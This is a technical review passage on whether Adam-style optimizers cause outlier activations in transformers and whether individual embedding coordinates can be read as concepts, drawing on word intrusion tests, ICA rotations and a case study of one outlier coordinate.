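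Changing the optimizer after pretraining has a small, inconsistent effect on outliers. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared Muon and Adam for fine-tuning on eight benchmarks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly higher on two and about the same on the other two. Fine-tuning is a weak test of what causes outliers because it starts from a network whose coordinates were already shaped by pretraining. An equivariant optimizer neither pushes signals onto the axes nor pushes existing signals off them.

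### How much of the blame falls on Adam

Adam alone is not enough to cause strong outliers. He et al. kept AdamW but removed the normalisation layers, and found only mild outliers at 1.2 billion parameters. Kurtosis still rose in those networks, so Adam may produce a weak alignment with the coordinate axes on its own, which normalisation and attention then amplify.

Whether outliers require Adam to work in the network's own axes depends on the rest of the network. In the GPT-2 model with a single gain and softmax-1, rotating Adam's axes reduced kurtosis from 140 to 3, so outliers there do require it. With one gain per coordinate, outliers persisted under OrthoAdam, with a kurtosis of 380.9, and when Muon trained all the matrices, with an excess kurtosis of 361. Neither result proves that outliers can form without any coordinate-wise optimizer, because gains are usually trained with Adam.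 Settling this would take a run with per-coordinate gains and plain SGD for every parameter, at a scale where Adam reliably produces outliers.

For standard transformers, the evidence best supports the view that Adam is one of several causes that work together. Attention and normalisation promote large signals, Adam may make them larger still, and the signals end up on single coordinates because Adam and the gains both act coordinate by coordinate. It is still unclear how a small initial alignment grows into one coordinate much larger than the rest, and none of these experiments followed an outlier from its first appearance.

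## Whether a single coordinate can be read as a concept

To check whether a coordinate stands for a concept, researchers usually list the words with the highest values on it and look for something they have in common. In unmodified word2vec and GloVe vectors, these words usually share little, although the same vectors contain interpretable directions that a change of axes can recover.

### The word intrusion test

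The standard check is the word intrusion test. The experimenter takes the four words with the highest values on a coordinate and adds an intruder, a word that ranks in the bottom half on that coordinate but in the top tenth on another. A person sees the five words in random order and picks the one that doesn't belong, so guessing gives a score of 20%. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (Faruqui et al., 2015) gives the example "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity", where "identity" is the intruder.

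In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) ran the test on each of the 300 coordinates of published GloVe and word2vec vectors. Three paid online workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. The researchers also tested two kinds of sparse vectors made from the same embeddings, with 1,000 coordinates each, most of them zero for any given word.

| Vectors | Made from GloVe | Made from word2vec |
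|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 22.97% | 26.08% |
| Sparse, method of Faruqui and colleagues | 28.18% | 41.75% |
| Sparse, SPINE | 68.35% | 74.83% |

With 300 questions, the standard error of a score near 20% is about 2.3 points, so GloVe's score is consistent with guessing and word2vec's is slightly too high to be explained by it. But a score slightly above 20% doesn't require special axes, because the top words on any direction, even a random one, all have high values along it, which makes them a little more alike than words picked at random.

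Subramanian and colleagues did not test a randomly rotated embedding, but word2vec's score of 26% may be close to what one would score, because its coordinates look randomly oriented in the statistical tests described earlier. GloVe, whose axes do differ from random directions in those tests, scored lower, though the difference is within chance variation.

The workers agreed with each other more often than they were right. At least two of them chose the same word in 76% of the GloVe questions, and all three did in 22%. Independent guesses would give 52% and 4%. One of five unrelated words can easily look odd to everybody without being the intruder, for example because it is the only proper name.

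Faruqui and colleagues had reported a much higher score for untouched vectors. Their three judges found the intruder in 57% of 100 questions, compared with 71% for the sparse versions. The questions covered 25 coordinates from each of four sets of vectors, including GloVe and skip-gram. If GloVe and skip-gram had each scored 25%, the other two sets would have needed to average 89% for the overall score to reach 57%.

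More likely, this test was easier. The same sparse method scored 71% on it but 28% and 42% in the study by Subramanian and colleagues, so scores are comparable only within one study. One reason may be that Faruqui and colleagues picked the coordinates with the highest variance, which would include any strong direction that lies close to an axis. They did not test a random rotation either, so we can't tell how much of the 57% depends on the axes.

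Another comparison by Subramanian and colleagues may show which words rank highest on GloVe's outlier coordinates. For "mathematics", "remote" and "internet", they found the coordinates where each word has its largest values and listed the top words for each coordinate. In GloVe, three of these lists appear for two words each, while the nine word2vec lists are all different. Three repeats would be very unlikely if each word's largest values fell on random coordinates out of 300, but they are easy to explain if a few coordinates are large for most words. One repeated list, "kashmir, algorithms, heat, computational", has no obvious theme, while another, "intelligence, government, foreign, security", comes closer to having one.

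### Automatic scores

Human judges are expensive, so some studies replace them with a computed score. *Interpretable Neural Embeddings with Sparse Self-Representation* (2023) divides the average distance between the intruder and a coordinate's top words by the average distance among those top words. A high ratio means the top words form a tight group far from the intruder. Since rotation preserves distances, the axes affect this score only by determining which words are compared.

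Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2017), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, based their score on human categories instead. They sorted more than 6,500 words into 110 groups, such as metals, jobs and cooking. For a group of average size, 91 words, they took the 455 words with the highest values on a coordinate and computed what percentage of the group was among them. They did the same with the 455 lowest values. Each coordinate's score was its highest percentage across both ends and all groups, and they averaged these scores over the coordinates.

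By this measure, a GloVe embedding with 300 coordinates and 50,000 words scored 12.0%. Vectors of independent Gaussian numbers scored 5.1%, and a space whose axes Şenel and colleagues built from the 110 categories scored 71.3%.

The Gaussian vectors are a poor control for the axes because they contain no clusters of related words, while a rotated GloVe would keep all of its clusters. If the values of two words from the same category had an average correlation of 0.2, the category furthest out on a random direction would have about 11% of its words among the top 455. Clusters that every rotation preserves could therefore account for nearly all of GloVe's 12.0%.

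Şenel and colleagues also retrained GloVe from different starting values. The category patterns were nearly identical apart from the order of the coordinates, with similar peak counts and total strengths. This is weak evidence that particular coordinates recur, since two random rotations of one embedding would probably have similar counts and totals too.

### Rotating towards readable axes

An embedding space can have readable directions even when its coordinates are unreadable. According to Şenel and colleagues, Park, Bak and Oh (2017) looked for such directions by rotating word vectors with methods from exploratory factor analysis. Factor analysts look for a "simple structure", in which each item has large values on only a few axes. One measure of this is the sum of the fourth powers of the coordinates. For the vector (1, 1) the sum is 2, and after a 45-degree rotation to about (1.41, 0)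 it is 4, while the length stays the same. Maximising such a sum over a whole vocabulary selects one rotation among the many that give the same loss.

Park, Bak and Oh measured readability with a distance ratio. Şenel and colleagues caution that a score computed from the embedding alone may not match human judgement. They also consider the ratio to be effectively proportional to Zobnin's score, so rotation may only redistribute readability among the coordinates.

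Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, used a different criterion. Independent component analysis (ICA) has three steps:

1. Subtract the average vector from every word vector.
2. Whiten the result, which means moving to the principal axes and rescaling each one to variance 1. The coordinates are then uncorrelated.
3. Rotate the whitened vectors until the values along each axis are as far from Gaussian as possible.

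In skip-gram vectors with 300 coordinates, one of the resulting axes had high values for "dishes", "meat" and "noodles", and another had high values for "cars", "car" and "ferrari". "Ferrari" also had a high value on an axis for Italian words, so two axes roughly describe it.

### Why non-Gaussian data can fix a rotation

Any rotation of whitened vectors is also white, so variances and correlations can't determine the third step. If the whitened cloud of words were Gaussian, it would look the same from every angle, and no rotation would be better than another.

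Now suppose the cloud is a mixture of two independent components, s₁ and s₂, with mean 0, variance 1 and excess kurtosis κ₁ and κ₂. Take a direction with weights w₁ and w₂, where w₁² + w₂² = 1. The average fourth power of the values along it is

w₁⁴(κ₁ + 3) + 6w₁²w₂² + w₂⁴(κ₂ + 3)

Subtracting 3, which equals 3(w₁² + w₂²)², leaves an excess kurtosis of

w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂

If both components have an excess kurtosis of 6, the direction halfway between them has an excess kurtosis of 3. With 300 such components, a direction spread evenly over all of them has an excess kurtosis of 0.02. Mixing makes values look more Gaussian, so the least Gaussian directions are the unmixed components. The method can't separate two or more Gaussian components, because they look the same under any rotation.

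Words are a favourable case because most topics concern few of them. A component that is present in 1% of words and absent from the rest has an excess kurtosis of about 95.

ICA also gives the same components when any invertible linear map is applied to the vectors. Whitening imposes nearly the same condition as Carrington and colleagues' constraint VVᵀ = I, which leaves only rotations free, so two embeddings related by an invertible map differ only by a rotation once they are whitened. The third step searches over all rotations, so it can find the same components from either embedding, although in practice it may stop at different local optima. ICA therefore removes all the freedom that the skip-gram loss leaves in the choice of vectors, including the stretching that changes cosine similarities.

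Only the order and signs of the axes remain undetermined. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024) orders the axes so that those with similar top words are next to each other. In GloVe vectors, for example, one stretch runs from an axis for Germany to axes for France, Canada and Australia. This order is useful for plotting, but it is a convention, like the ordering rule of Carrington and colleagues.

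The readable axes therefore depend on the pattern of word vectors that the corpus and the loss produce. A researcher could rotate the stored vectors at random and still recover the same axes, so readable axes can exist even if the stored coordinates mean nothing.

### Axes that recur between languages and models

If the axes come from the data, separate models trained on similar data should share them. Yamagiwa and colleagues tested this with fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, each trained on its own corpus. They applied ICA to 50,000 words in each language separately, without using translations, and then paired the axes whose values correlated most strongly across translated words. The matching axes included ones for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals.

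Pairing the best matches can exaggerate agreement, and the published heatmaps show only the 100 best-matched axes out of 300. Yamagiwa and colleagues paired principal components in the same way and found much weaker alignment, which serves as a control. This difference makes sense because ICA can separate components of nearly equal strength if their values are far from Gaussian, whereas principal component analysis tends to mix them.

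English fastText also shared axes with BERT, whose vectors depend on the surrounding sentence. The strongest matches again included first names and ships. Yamagiwa and colleagues extended the comparison to five image models. The one they matched to fastText had learned to align images with text, so that result is less surprising than it looks.

The way word vectors form could plausibly explain the recurrence. Skip-gram approximates a table of which words occur together, and people write about ships, meals and relatives in every language. If each topic leaves a sparse pattern in the table, and training preserves it, ICA will find similar patterns in different embeddings, even if their random starting values and optimizer axes differ.

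### Giving stored coordinates a meaning

Researchers can also align readable axes with the stored coordinates by adding loss terms that depend on individual coordinates. These terms are related to the penalties that remove rotation freedom, but are stronger. SPINE applies them after the embeddings are trained, using a small network that converts each 300-coordinate vector into 1,000 values between 0 and 1 and is trained to reconstruct the original vector from them. One penalty applies when a coordinate's average over the vocabulary exceeds 0.15. A second adds a(1 − a) for every value a, which is lowest at 0 and 1 and so discourages values in between.

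SPINE's high intrusion scores may partly reflect how it was tuned. Subramanian and colleagues tuned it with an automatic measure of how coherent a coordinate's top words are, whereas the competing sparse method used settings tuned for word similarity. They also found that using 2,000 or more coordinates improved readability but made the vectors perform much worse in practical tasks.

*Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure* (Şenel, Utlu and colleagues, 2018) changed the GloVe loss. It assigned each coordinate a concept from Roget's Thesaurus and added a term to the loss that decreases as the words listed under that concept get larger values on the coordinate. Related words outside the thesaurus lists also got larger values on the matching coordinate, and scores on similarity and analogy tests did not drop. Good embeddings with readable coordinates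 therefore exist, but the ordinary loss does not favor them.

### A possible readable coordinate in a transformer

An informal study followed an outlier from the start of training in a GPT-2-sized model with 768 coordinates and 11 layers. The model came from modded-nanogpt, a public project for fast training. After 600 steps, three coordinates had averages far from the others' just before the output layer, with the largest at coordinate 275.

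The study interprets coordinate 275 as a measure of uncertainty. A model's best prediction without information about the context is the overall frequency of each token. This model's output layer has no bias terms to store these frequencies, so they must come from the residual stream. When the normalised vector, which has length √768 (about 27.7), points entirely in the negative direction of coordinate 275, the predictions come close to the token frequencies. A neuron that detects an ambiguous context can lower the coordinate, and one that detects a specific fact can raise it.

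The coordinate's role began with a random starting value. "The" makes up 3.4% of the training text, and the most extreme entry in its starting vector was −3.72, at coordinate 275. This gave the coordinate an average of −0.22 over running text, one of the most lopsided of the 768. A feedback loop followed:

1. In the first step, tokens that often follow "the" got negative values on coordinate 275 of their output vectors, and most other tokens got positive ones.
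2. The tokens with negative values were mostly common ones. To make common tokens more likely, the MLP neurons on average pushed the coordinate down in the second step, and 98% of its activations became more negative.
3. Almost every input to the output layer now had a negative value there, so the same coordinate could raise the probability of common tokens in any context, and the next steps strengthened it further.

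This account explains why the signal ended up on coordinate 275 rather than its neighbours, but not why it ended up on only a few coordinates. The −3.72 makes up less than 2% of the squared length of the starting vector for "the". Under plain gradient descent, the loop should strengthen the whole direction of that vector, including its other 767 coordinates. The study's toy models, trained with SGD, fit this expectation. With ordinary random starts, the learned pattern spread over both available coordinates, and it settled on one only when that coordinate started at 10.

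An axis-dependent optimizer could supply the missing step. Modded-nanogpt normally trains the hidden weight matrices with Muon and the embeddings and output vectors with Adam. If this run kept that setup, Adam updated the output vectors where the loop began.

The label "uncertainty" also fits a combination of coordinates better than it fits coordinate 275 alone. The combination that best reproduces the token frequencies has about half of its magnitude on coordinate 275 and a quarter each on coordinates 360 and 573. Compared with coordinate 275, coordinate 360 favours capitalised tokens of the kind that begin documents, and coordinate 573 favours word fragments. Coordinate 275 is a good candidate for a readable outlier, but the case is not yet strong because the study covers one run and does not compare these coordinates with random directions.

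### Privileged directions that are not coordinates

Some work from 2026 uses "privileged" for directions unrelated to the stored axes. Guda starts from the output vector of the token a model is about to predict, such as "Paris". The method removes that direction from the residual stream and ranks the remaining directions by how much the stream varies along them over a set of prompts.

Guda then scrambled groups of these directions at about 70% of the depth of ten models while they were writing. Scrambling the group with the most variation changed the text after 1.17 tokens on average, compared with 5.63 for the next group and 22.86 for 12 random directions. The random directions carry much less variation, so part of this difference may come from the size of the disturbance. Guda acknowledges that the random control is imperfect and proposes repeating the geometric analysis around tokens that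 the model did not predict.

Guda also finds it striking that the predicted token's direction is at 84 to 87 degrees to the directions of greatest variation, but these angles are somewhat closer to alignment than chance would produce. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically more than 89 degrees from any given one.

As Guda describes it, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, makes a similar claim. They measured how changes in the residual stream affect the model's output, and found a narrow region of the stream in the middle layers that strongly influences the output, surrounded by a much larger remainder.

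Both claims could be true in a model with arbitrary coordinates, because rotating the residual stream and its weights together would also rotate these directions. Guda likewise contrasts this structure with a fixed basis.

### Whether an outlier coordinate is also a meaningful one

A coordinate's average value over the vocabulary is not a reliable guide to whether it encodes a particular concept. In the GloVe embedding trained by Şenel and colleagues, coordinate 221 averages about 0.37 over the vocabulary and 0.38 over words for jobs, so a high value does not help identify a job word. Coordinate 57 averages −0.05 over the vocabulary and 0.44 over the same job words, so a high value on it is evidence that a word names a job.

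Average intrusion scores can't show whether outlier coordinates can be read as concepts, because there are so few of them. If two of GloVe's 300 coordinates were perfectly readable and the rest were at chance, the average score would rise by only about half a percentage point.

When researchers have linked an outlier in a transformer to a recognisable property, it has usually been token frequency, position or punctuation. Coordinate 275, for example, encodes token frequency. These properties of text are much broader than concepts such as cars or meals. Massive activations carry even less content, since replacing them with their averages hardly affects the model.

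A direct test would select the outlier coordinates by size before anyone looks at their top words, then ask many intrusion questions about each one. With 30 questions built from separate groups of a coordinate's top words, a judge guessing at random would get 12 or more right only about 1% of the time. The intruders should be as common as the top words, since a judge might otherwise spot them by their rarity alone.

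The same judges should score random directions, the strongest principal components and ICA axes of the same vectors. In a transformer, the comparison should include the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which work much like SPINE. Retraining with other seeds would show whether an outlier coordinate with the same meaning appears each time, even if its index changes.

Even if a coordinate's top words suggested a clear concept, the network might not use the coordinate that way. One could test this for coordinate 275 by raising or lowering it by a fixed amount, checking whether the predictions move away from or towards the token frequencies, and comparing the effect with that of same-sized changes along random directions.

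The most informative test may be to compare an outlier coordinate with the nearest strong principal component. If the coordinate is easier to interpret than random directions but no easier than that component, its meaning comes from the component, and the optimizer has at most determined which axis the component lies near.
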